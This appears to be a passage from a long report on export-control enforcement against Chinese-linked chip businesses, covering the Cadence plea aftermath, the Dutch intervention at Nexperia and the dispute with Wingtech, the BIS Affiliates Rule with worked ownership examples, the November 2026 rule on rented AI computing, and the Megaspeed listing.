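The plea agreement does not protect individuals from prosecution, but the Justice Department's summary page, last updated in September 2025, mentions no charges against any. Cadence dismissed the sales director in February 2021 and the salesperson in September 2024. Both lived in China, where American prosecutors would have had little chance of arresting them. Their location does not explain the lack of charges over decisions made by managers elsewhere, though it is harder to prove that one manager acted wilfully than to prove what a company's employees collectively knew. Lip-Bu Tan, now chief executive of Intel, ran Cadence throughout the period of the sales. Neither the statement of facts nor the BIS order names him.

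In a March 2026 case over AI servers, by contrast, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China, but did not charge the company. The contractor has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

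BIS has also continued to act against sales to Chinese military research bodies. In August 2026 it settled with Plexon, a Texas company that had sold about $180,000 of brain-recording equipment to a listed military medical academy through a distributor. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* reports that BIS suspended the whole $1.7 million penalty on conditions that include an outside audit.

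Cadence's business does not seem to have suffered much. The company reported a record $8.1 billion order backlog and record hardware sales for the second quarter of 2026. The plea agreement provides for three years' probation from sentencing and annual compliance reports to prosecutors. Cadence must also audit its export controls twice for BIS and submit the first report by 1 March 2027.

### A parent's duty to know

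US export rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer it when a person consciously disregards known facts or avoids learning them. The BIS charges over CSCC required only this "reason to know", but the criminal charge required a wilful violation. Prosecutors based their case for wilfulness largely on what Cadence China's employees knew and did.

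Paul, Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement* points out that the American parent, not the subsidiary, pleaded guilty. The Department of Justice's *Information*, the formal charge, treats Cadence China as a separate entity that conspired with its parent, but also attributes the acts of the subsidiary's employees to the parent. In a later filing, Cadence still described the case as "primarily involving sales initiated by a Cadence subsidiary".

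Prosecuting Cadence for its subsidiary's conduct in the 56 exports was arguably harsh, because local staff deliberately misled their colleagues. That argument is much weaker for the Phytium transfer, which Cadence's own lawyers helped to arrange after the company had discovered who CSCC was.

Because Cadence settled, no court ruled on how far a parent is responsible for facts that its subsidiary's staff conceal. A parent would have a better defence than Cadence if its own records contained no evidence of the real customer. Cadence's compliance staff identified the university from contact and installation details in the company's files, and they could have made the same search in 2015.

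## Nexperia and its Chinese owner Wingtech

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by China's Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia. It believed that the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production capacity, money and knowledge to a foreign company he controlled. The alleged transfer was between companies under the same man's control, whereas Imagination's critics object to licences it sold to customers.

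Nexperia's business began within Philips and later belonged to the Dutch company NXP, which sold it to Chinese investors in 2017. Wingtech acquired a majority stake in December 2019, according to *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (Karremans, 2025), a timeline that the Dutch economic affairs minister sent to parliament. Wingtech owns Nexperia through a Hong Kong holding company, Yuching.

### What Nexperia makes

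Most of Nexperia's products are mature chips, not the advanced processors subject to AI controls. They include single transistors, rectifiers that let current flow in only one direction, and devices that protect circuits from static electricity. The performance test in the US chip rules doesn't apply to rectifiers because they do no calculations. But cars and household electronics need large numbers of these parts, and a missing one can stop an assembly line.

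Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines to be cut, packaged and tested. The head of its Chinese business said a plant in Dongguan had handled about 70% of shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The European factories and the Dongguan plant therefore depended heavily on each other.

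Karremans told parliament that Nexperia was the last company able to make such "legacy" chips in Europe. That is an overstatement, since Infineon and STMicroelectronics also make simple chips there.

### Wingtech's listing and the talks with the ministry

Because of Nexperia's Chinese ownership, Britain made it sell the Newport Wafer Fab and Germany excluded it from subsidy programmes. In late 2023, Nexperia asked the Dutch economics ministry to help it gain recognition as a Dutch company, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025).

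The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia, a separate company, was not on the list, but on 29 September 2025 the US announced the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Wingtech's restrictions to it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) writes that Nexperia had promised the Dutch state it would change its governance but failed to do so. Van Gerven describes Zhang as resisting measures that would have qualified Nexperia as fully Dutch. But Zhang may not have been free to make every change. Karremans's timeline shows that some options needed the Chinese government's consent, which the ministry began discussing with Beijing in July 2025.

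### The allegations against Zhang

The minister, Karremans, set out his case in two letters to parliament, both titled *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). In the first, dated 14 October, he alleged that Zhang had improperly moved production capacity, funds and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned outside Nexperia. In the second, dated 19 November, he added that there were plans to close or sharply reduce the European factories and research sites once enough had moved. Karremans wrote that Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared without intervention. He did not name the foreign company or identify any patent or machine.

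Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) relies on unnamed sources, who said Zhang planned to ship machines out of the German and British sites and transfer patents from the Netherlands to China.

The wafer orders are better documented. Zhang controls WingSkySemi, a Shanghai wafer factory. According to court records published by the Dutch newspaper NRC, he forced Nexperia to order more than $200 million of wafers from it, although Nexperia needed less than $100 million worth. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch Nexperia takeover saga partly driven by CEO misappropriating USD200 million* summarises the records. The order was worth about a tenth of Nexperia's annual revenue. Taylor Wessing adds that WingSkySemi was in economic difficulty, so the money could have helped keep it going. WingSkySemi fits the minister's description of the foreign company, but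 his letters do not confirm that he meant WingSkySemi.

Karremans wrote in November that Zhang had acted against the shareholders' interests. He wrote in the December timeline that the changes had the shareholder's support. Both statements can be true, because Wingtech is a listed company with many investors, and a deal that helps its founder's private factory may cost the other investors money.

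Zhang has said he strengthened production in China to protect the supply chain from geopolitical shocks, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Court upholds suspension and orders six month probe into Nexperia*. Wingtech said an impartial inquiry would show that its actions were appropriate. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Zhang's lawyers described him as a successful businessman guiding Nexperia through a difficult political period. A company expecting US restrictions has a good reason to find a Chinese wafer supplier. That explains why Nexperia might buy from WingSkySemi, but not why it would order twice what it needed, unless it was stockpiling.

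### How know-how can move without a sale

Wingtech already owned Nexperia, so there was no new takeover to review. Most know-how for making simple chips is not subject to strict export controls, and the minister does not accuse Nexperia in his letters of breaking export law.

An owner can move know-how within a group in several ordinary ways. It appoints the chief executive, who can replace the managers of a research team or decide which factory will make a new product. If engineers in different countries use the same design database, a manager can share a file by changing someone's access rights. The group can also assign patents from one company to another with a few signatures.

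An order for wafers can transfer technology too. A factory cannot make another company's transistor without knowing its layout, the thickness of each layer and the tests the finished part must pass. If Nexperia ordered wafers of its own designs from WingSkySemi, it would have had to share much of this information, and WingSkySemi's engineers would have learned more by correcting faults in the first batches. Ordinary outsourcing also transfers technology this way, so the order alone does not prove an attempt to strip Nexperia of its technology.

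Company law can cover some of these transfers because courts applying it consider who made a decision and whether that person stood to gain. Nexperia's European directors used it against Zhang in the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes within companies.

### The order and Zhang's suspension

The ministry received its first reports of the alleged transfers on 18 September 2025. Karremans decided in principle to intervene on 25 September and issued the order on 30 September, the day after the United States announced its rule. He told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any country and without consulting one. He may have made the decision himself, but he knew the US position. Court documents showed that US officials had warned the Dutch government that Nexperia could escape the restrictions only if Zhang left, according to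 Crypto News Navigator.

Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had issued an order under it before, according to the lawyer Hennis's *Nexperia* (2025). For up to a year, the order let Karremans block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or survival. He insisted that the state had not taken control of the company and that normal production and exports could continue.

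On 1 October several directors asked the Enterprise Chamber to investigate. According to the law firm CMS, the chamber suspended Zhang the same day, although the minister's timeline gives 2 October. Hennis writes that the chamber had never before granted such relief without a hearing. On 7 October, after hearing the parties, it confirmed the suspension, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

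Wingtech appealed on 26 November. According to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*, it argued that the 1 October decisions, taken "in a single day", were procedurally flawed, partly because of the Dutch state's role.

### China's export controls and the shortages

On 4 October China began requiring licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites to customers. Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* calls this a temporary export ban. Karremans wrote that uncertainty and long waits for licences caused shortages and stopped production at some companies. Honda temporarily halted factories in China and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*.

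In October, Nexperia's Dutch managers also halted wafer shipments to its Chinese factories, saying that the factories had not paid, though Nexperia has denied stopping them altogether. The Chinese export controls were therefore not the only cause of the disruption, because the factories need wafers to make the packaged chips they export.

On 1 November the White House disclosed in a fact sheet that Washington and Beijing had discussed restoring supplies, and China began granting exemptions. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November because, he said, exports were resuming, the court's measures remained in place, and Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the transfers. The company still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

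Dow Jones at first reported that the Netherlands had handed control of Nexperia back to Wingtech. *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) carries a correction that the decision did not affect the court's measures.

In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member of the Volt party accepted that the government had needed to intervene but criticised its approach as messy. Volt asked whether Karremans had foreseen China's reaction and why parliament had heard nothing from him until 14 October. Karremans said he had kept the order confidential because it involved sensitive business information, and had published a statement on 12 October only because others had disclosed the order.

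### What the Enterprise Chamber found in 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept its measures in place. According to Rechtspraak's English summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the chamber found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also saw indications that Zhang had changed strategy without consulting colleagues, stopped keeping to agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers, whose dismissal he had announced.

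These are only grounds for doubt, because a ruling of mismanagement would require the investigators' report. The summary contains no finding that Nexperia's machines, patents or know-how went to China. The chamber also said that the minister's order played no role in its decision, so the ruling neither supports nor undermines his intervention.

The investigation also covers the split that followed the October measures. No report was public by early December 2026, and the court normally keeps such reports confidential.

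### Two companies under one name

Nexperia's Chinese units have operated outside the Dutch company's control since October 2025. Nexperia accuses them of setting up unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating corporate seals, the stamps that make a document binding in China. The Chinese side also has complaints, and Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech May Seek USD8 Billion in Damages Over Nexperia Control Dispute* reports that Nexperia's interim managers dismissed senior employees who were Chinese or of Chinese heritage.

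Without European wafers, the Chinese units looked for other suppliers. A letter to their distributors named WingSkySemi as the planned source of 30,000 automotive-grade wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware calls it the most likely supplier for the 12-inch wafers they now use. Neither company had confirmed this, according to Jacobs in *Nexperia China begins making its own chips after split with Dutch parent*. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang Jie, 2026), a report in the state-run China Daily, says the head of Nexperia China stated in August 2026 that it had reached mass production less than 11 months after the cutoff.

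Nexperia's Dutch side does not make 12-inch wafers, so its Chinese units cannot simply have copied a European production line. But the Chinese units make the same kinds of products as the Dutch side, and WingSkySemi had worked with Nexperia before the split. WingSkySemi may have been using Nexperia's designs, its own or a mixture.

### The dispute in late 2026

The two sides are now suing each other. In May 2026 Wingtech asked a court in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (nearly $1.2 billion) from Nexperia and three of its executives, and for a transfer of shares, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech Sues Nexperia in China Seeking $1.2 Billion and Control of Equity* (2026). Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026) reports that on 28 August the court froze stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until 2029. Nexperia called the freeze a routine step and said it did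 not affect its operations because it had already lost control of those companies.

In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units in Amsterdam, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in breach of internal agreements. Wingtech said the claim was for $2 billion and rejected all of it, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. The Dongguan court had just barred six respondents in a related case from disposing of Nexperia shares or specified intellectual property.

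Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that on 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. One demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Wingtech must also stop obstructing Nexperia's financing, partnerships and licensing. Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. The court called Wingtech's conduct an "abuse of law".

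Wingtech said it would appeal. It argues that the ruling has no factual basis and no legal effect in China, and that it amounts to an anti-suit injunction, an order that stops a party from pursuing a case in another country's courts. The Amsterdam court can pressure Wingtech through its assets and rights in the Netherlands, but it cannot make a Chinese court drop a case.

Wingtech also says the Netherlands is expropriating its investment. In February the court rejected that description because Yuching still owns the shares and the administrator holds them only temporarily. But the court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a minority or majority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest. The officials deny preparing to sell a majority stake or trying to split the company.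 They say returning control to Wingtech could endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries.

Interim chief executive Stefan Tilger said that month that a reunion was still possible, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). But the two sides cannot agree on sharing financial information. IO+'s *Nexperia parent company risks (reputational) damage* (2026) reported in May that Wingtech's auditor had refused to approve the company's accounts because it could not see enough of the foreign business, putting Wingtech at risk of delisting.

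### What the intervention protected and what it cost

Nexperia's European factories are still running, and Zhang cannot close them or move their machines while the court's measures last. If he was about to do so, the intervention saved an important European supplier, but the strongest evidence for that plan is not public. Karremans offered members of parliament a confidential briefing, and outsiders can only compare his account with press reports.

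Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the loss of five Chinese subsidiaries led to one-off losses equal to more than half of Nexperia's $2.04 billion revenue for 2025. Revenue held steady, but Nexperia lost the subsidiaries only in the fourth quarter, so the 2026 accounts will give a better idea of the damage. Wingtech's revenue collapsed, and carmakers lost production although they had no part in the dispute.

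The minister's order is not solely to blame. The court suspended Zhang independently and still controls the shares, more than a year after the minister suspended his own measure. The court's intervention alone might have stopped Zhang, but Karremans could not be sure of that when he issued the order. China might also have reacted just as strongly to a court removing a Chinese owner's control as to a minister doing so.

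The Dutch intervention probably protected factories more than knowledge. Nexperia's Chinese units say they found other wafers and resumed mass production in under a year. If so, they either already had the know-how they needed or could get it from Chinese suppliers, and a Dutch order could not have changed that.

Karremans had wanted Europe and China to stay dependent on each other because he believed this made supplies more secure. Both halves of Nexperia are now reducing that dependence. The Chinese units buy wafers in China, while the Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

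## Rules that follow ownership: the Affiliates Rule and parent-company tests

The Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia, took effect on 29 September 2025. Six weeks later, the United States suspended it as part of a trade deal with China.

The US rules on advanced chips use a different test, which depends on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS did not suspend that test, and in November 2026 it extended the test to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

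### How the Affiliates Rule counts shares

Before the Affiliates Rule, a listing covered the named company and its branches in the same country, but not its separate subsidiaries. BIS explains in the rule (Federal Register, 2025) that it spent a lot of effort listing such companies one by one. For example, the United States restricted Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. By then the group had used some of them to bypass the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

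The Affiliates Rule automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%. The same rule applies to owners on BIS's similar Military End-User List and to owners under certain Treasury sanctions. Ownership can be indirect, because the rule treats a covered company as a listed owner of the companies in which it holds a stake.

An Entity List entry may require a licence for every item under US jurisdiction, with a presumption of refusal, or it may cover fewer items and allow case-by-case review. If a company has several listed owners, it is subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of them, however small that owner's stake. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) points out that if any of the owners is subject to a version of the foreign direct product rule, the company is too.

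The rule covers only foreign companies. A US company is not covered even if a listed party owns half or more of it, according to the National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*, though the company is still responsible for its own exports.

A covered company can ask BIS to amend its owner's entry so that the restrictions no longer extend to the company. A committee of officials from several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, decides on the request. The committee can add a company to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or amend an entry. BIS expected about 30 of these requests a year.

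### Three examples with numbers

Suppose listed company A owns 30% of company C, and listed company B owns 20%. Together they own 50%, which is enough for the rule to cover C. If A's entry calls for case-by-case license review and B's calls for a presumption of denial, license applications to supply C face a presumption of denial, even though B owns the smaller share. If B sold one percentage point of its stake to an unlisted investor, the listed companies' combined share would fall to 49% and the rule would no longer cover C.

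Now suppose A owns 50% of B, an unlisted company, and B owns 50% of C. The rule covers B because A owns half of B, and it covers C because B owns half of C. It does not multiply the stakes, so it covers C even though A's financial interest in C is only 25% (0.5 × 0.5). It would also cover a fourth company half owned by C, although A's interest in that company would be only 12.5%.

Finally, suppose A owns 25% of B, and B owns all of C. A's interest in C is again 25%, but the rule covers neither B nor C. A's stake in B is too small to restrict B, so B's ownership of C does not restrict C.

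A has the same financial interest in C in the last two examples, but the rule gives opposite results. The difference is partly justified, because an owner of half a company can usually block its decisions, and that company can do the same to one it half owns, whereas a 25% shareholder can often be outvoted. But a listed group that knows the rule can choose an ownership structure that avoids it.

### When the percentage is unknown

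Many companies do not publish their owners, so the rule came with a new warning sign, Red Flag 29. An exporter that knows, or has reason to know, that a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how much, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* explains. If the exporter cannot, it must resolve the doubt another way, apply for a licence or find an exemption. The application must name the listed owners and describe how the exporter tried to establish the percentage. If BIS determines that the stake is below half, it returns the application with a note that no licence is needed.

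An exporter that gets the ownership percentage wrong can be liable even if it acted in good faith. In an FAQ that Morrison Foerster cites, BIS says the restrictions apply even if the exporter lacks "knowledge", although BIS may consider knowledge when it sets a penalty.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, the rule does not automatically cover companies that a listed party controls without owning half, but a large minority stake or overlapping board membership is a red flag for diversion. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) adds that BIS expects extra checks in such cases. The exporter must then consider whether the goods are likely to reach the listed party. If its enquiries settle the doubt, it can ship without a licence that the Affiliates Rule would otherwise require.

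BIS lists some addresses at which many suspect companies have registered, often the offices of corporate-services firms. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company located elsewhere is not restricted just because its parent operates at one of these addresses. BIS accepted that such a company may not present the same risk.

### Bitmain, the Hygon ventures and Nexperia under the rule

The rule would not connect Bitmain to Sophgo, which has no known stake in Bitmain. Restrictions pass from a listed owner to the companies it owns, so they would not pass from Sophgo up to its shareholder Zhan Ketuan and then down to Bitmain, which he co-founded. Even if BIS listed Zhan himself, neither his 22.6% stake in Sophgo nor the 36% of Bitmain he initially held would reach the threshold alone.

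The Affiliates Rule would still make a difference to Sophgo's own subsidiaries, which BIS has had to list one by one. If the rule were in force, a new subsidiary half owned by Sophgo would be restricted from the day it was registered.

The Affiliates Rule would have treated AMD's two Chinese ventures differently if it had existed in 2019 and BIS had listed only Sugon. Sugon was the majority owner of AMD's partner THATIC, which owned 70% of Hygon and 49% of HMC. The restrictions would have passed from Sugon to THATIC and then to Hygon, but not to HMC, because THATIC's stake in it was one percentage point below the 50% threshold. BIS would still have had to list HMC, which held the licensed processor design, by name.

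Nexperia is the simplest case to classify because Wingtech owns it through the Hong Kong company Yuching. The rule would therefore cover Yuching, Nexperia and the subsidiaries in which Nexperia holds at least half. In the Amsterdam court's view, Yuching still owns the shares now under an administrator. If BIS agrees, the restrictions will return when the rule does, even though Wingtech no longer runs Nexperia. Nexperia could then ask to be excluded from Wingtech's entry, and its best argument would be its break with Zhang Xuezheng.

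The rule might not cover WingSkySemi, the Shanghai factory that Zhang controls, because Wingtech's listing does not extend to its founder's separate holdings. Unless Wingtech or other listed parties own at least half of WingSkySemi, the rule would restrict the European company that placed the disputed wafer orders but not the factory that received them.

### Why BIS chose ownership over control

BIS modelled its test on a 50% rule that the Treasury had applied to sanctions for years. It argued that exporters already check ownership for sanctions purposes and could use the same checks. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* describes the BIS version as broader, because exporters have to compare the restrictions on every relevant shareholder and apply the strictest.

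A control test would cover more of the ties in these cases, but control is harder to establish than ownership. Accounts differ on whether AMD controlled HMC, for example, although its 51% stake is not in doubt. An exporter can look up a shareholding, whereas a control test could require it to settle such a dispute before every shipment. However, a fixed ownership threshold also lets a listed group work out exactly how many shares it needs to sell to avoid the rule.

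BIS seems to have had doubts about the threshold. It invited comments on whether 50% was too high and kept the power to list by name a company below the threshold if there is evidence of a risk. The rule received 29 public comments.

### The suspension and its extension

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced new controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. President Trump and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and, in exchange, China suspended its October controls worldwide. China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers.

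The suspension took effect on 10 November 2025. Freshfields' *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule Expanding End-User Export Controls for One Year* notes that it applies to every company the rule would cover, not only Chinese ones. Subsidiaries of listed Russian companies therefore also benefited from a bargain with China, though other sanctions may still apply to them.

On 24 September 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries had extended their truce to 10 January 2027. BIS published a notice extending the rule's suspension to the same date on 9 November, a day before the rule was due to take effect again. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and left the public comments to be considered in later rulemaking.

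The rule's text is unchanged, and unless BIS acts, the rule will return when the suspension ends, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The first suspension ran through 9 November, and the rule was due back the next day. On the same pattern, it would return on 11 January, although the National Law Review gives the date as 10 January. BIS had announced no further change by late November.

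Lawyers disagree about what applies in the meantime. Crowell & Moring tells exporters that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues despite the suspension. But Baker McKenzie reports that BIS suspended all the amendments the rule had made, and Red Flag 29 was one of them. Baker McKenzie's account fits the rule's text better. An exporter that sees signs of diversion must still investigate them, because that duty predates the rule.

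### Benefits, costs and the use of the rule in trade talks

The rule's main advantage is speed. BIS took about two years to list Inspur's subsidiaries, and delays can be longer when trade talks discourage new listings. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. The Affiliates Rule was suspended for almost all of that time, so for a year a listed group could open new subsidiaries that neither the rule nor a new listing restricted.

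The cost of checking ownership falls mostly on law-abiding exporters. The government's free screening list shows only named parties, so Kelley Drye's *Decoding BIS's New 50 Percent Rule* advises companies that they will need to pay outside providers for ownership checks. BIS acknowledges that private companies are harder to research. It argues that exporters already do this work, but that argument is stronger for American firms, which must follow Treasury sanctions everywhere, than for a foreign distributor that resells American parts and has had less to do with those sanctions.

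BIS estimated that the Entity List changes would lead to about 175 additional licence applications a year, a small number for a rule with worldwide reach. The number of applications is a poor measure of the total burden, because an exporter may spend weeks checking a customer that turns out to be acceptable, or drop a doubtful customer without applying.

China's rare-earth controls came soon enough after the rule to look like retaliation, although the timing alone does not prove it. The later bargain is better evidence that Beijing took the rule seriously, since China gave up or postponed valuable controls in return for the rule's suspension. Rare-earth supplies also matter to American security, so the exchange may have been sensible even if the rule was needed.

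But using the rule this way has made it less effective. Exporters don't know whether to spend money on systems for a rule that Washington may suspend again. Listed groups have had more than a year to reduce a stake to 49% or move a business to a founder's other company. If the rule returns, it will probably catch subsidiaries set up for evasion less reliably than ordinary ones, whose owners had no reason to reorganise.

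The Affiliates Rule would add less to the controls on advanced AI chips than its wording suggests, because the headquarters test already covers most Chinese-owned buyers. It would matter more for older chips, software, machinery and parts that an unlisted Chinese company can usually buy without a licence.

### The headquarters test and the May 2026 guidance

Under the headquarters test, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad, even if no company in its group is listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how this requirement came into doubt in 2025. The requirement began on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most tightly controlled chips, into a new section with a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS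 announced in May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not. It told exporters where to find the procedure for reporting their own violations and, until further notice, allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using chips they already had. The guidance created no new restriction, but it came a year after the announcement that had caused the confusion.

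The table compares the headquarters test with the Affiliates Rule. It applies the current rules to the two Hygon ventures' 2019 ownership shares and assumes that BIS had listed the ventures' Chinese owners but not the ventures themselves.

| Company | Share owned by listed parties | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Headquarters test, for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitmain | None reported | Not covered | Covered: based in Beijing |
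| Bitdeer | None reported | Not covered | Not covered if its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore, as its filings suggest |
| HMC | 49% | Not covered | Covered: based in Chengdu |
| Hygon | 70% | Covered | Covered: based in Chengdu |
| Nexperia | Majority, through Yuching | Covered | Covered: Chinese ultimate parent |
| Lin's employer, the invented design company | None | Not covered | Covered: Beijing parent |

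The headquarters test covers more of these companies but far fewer products. Nexperia makes transistors and rectifiers, and its factories need materials, machinery and software much more than AI processors, so the Affiliates Rule would affect it more than the headquarters test would. The headquarters test also depends on identifying the group's ultimate parent, and there may be no single parent if a founder holds several companies separately.

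### The November 2026 rule on chips and rented computing

A company can rent time on an AI chip in another country and use it over the internet. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import restricted processors could therefore rent them, although the legal position was not entirely settled.

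On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

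The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure the rules use for a single chip. That equals 2,500 chips at 4,800 units each, the threshold for the most tightly controlled class, or 750 faster chips at 16,000 units each. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips among several buildings if the sites work as one pool.

The rule also covers access through an intermediary. Holland & Knight give the example of a data centre customer that has no Chinese parent but rents computing power to train an AI model for a Chinese company. The chip exporter may have to know about both the data centre's customer and the company the model is for. It must be able to show what the data centre found out about its users, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. Control therefore matters here in a way that it does not under the Affiliates Rule. In Holland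 & Knight's reading, if the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

The National Law Review points out that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the companies report them, but not if they include generative AI models.

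The same rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The new requirement does not apply if the end user or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Microsoft's data centre in Malaysia would therefore be exempt, but a Malaysian company buying the same chips would need a licence.

The rule requires foundries and packaging companies to get a licence to ship the most tightly controlled chips anywhere in the world, unless the designer is approved or authorised. This should close most of the gap that Senator Warren had complained about, since a foundry can no longer avoid a licence just because the chips are going to a country outside the older controls. The rule also affects designers with no Chinese connection. Companies in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as authorised, so they need full approval from BIS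 to avoid disruption.

WilmerHale raises doubts about the legal basis of the computing controls. BIS had supported a bill that would have expanded its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. A data centre operator could cite that support to challenge the rule in court. The administration was also divided over whether to issue the rule, and BIS's announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

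### Megaspeed and the companies around it

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that once belonged to 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. It bought finished processors, whereas the concern with Bitmain, Hygon and Imagination was chip design. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that uses public records, cites reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with US$4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025.

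The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The Justice Department is running a parallel criminal investigation.

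Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that investigators have been examining both Megaspeed's ownership and whether it smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Either line of inquiry could establish a violation. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, sales of restricted chips to it generally needed a licence from November 2023, even if all the chips stayed in Malaysia. If its parent was in Singapore, investigators would need to show that the chips went to China or that Megaspeed bought them on behalf of a Chinese company.

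C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. This justifies further investigation but falls well short of proving that the group's ultimate parent is there. Having had a Chinese owner in the past isn't proof either, because the test depends on who the parent is at the time of the export.

On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies: Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). BIS found a "significant risk" that the seven would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not find that any of them had done so. A Commerce official told reporters that the other six all had some link to Megaspeed, but a link can be anything from a parent company to a shared director, an office or a customer relationship.

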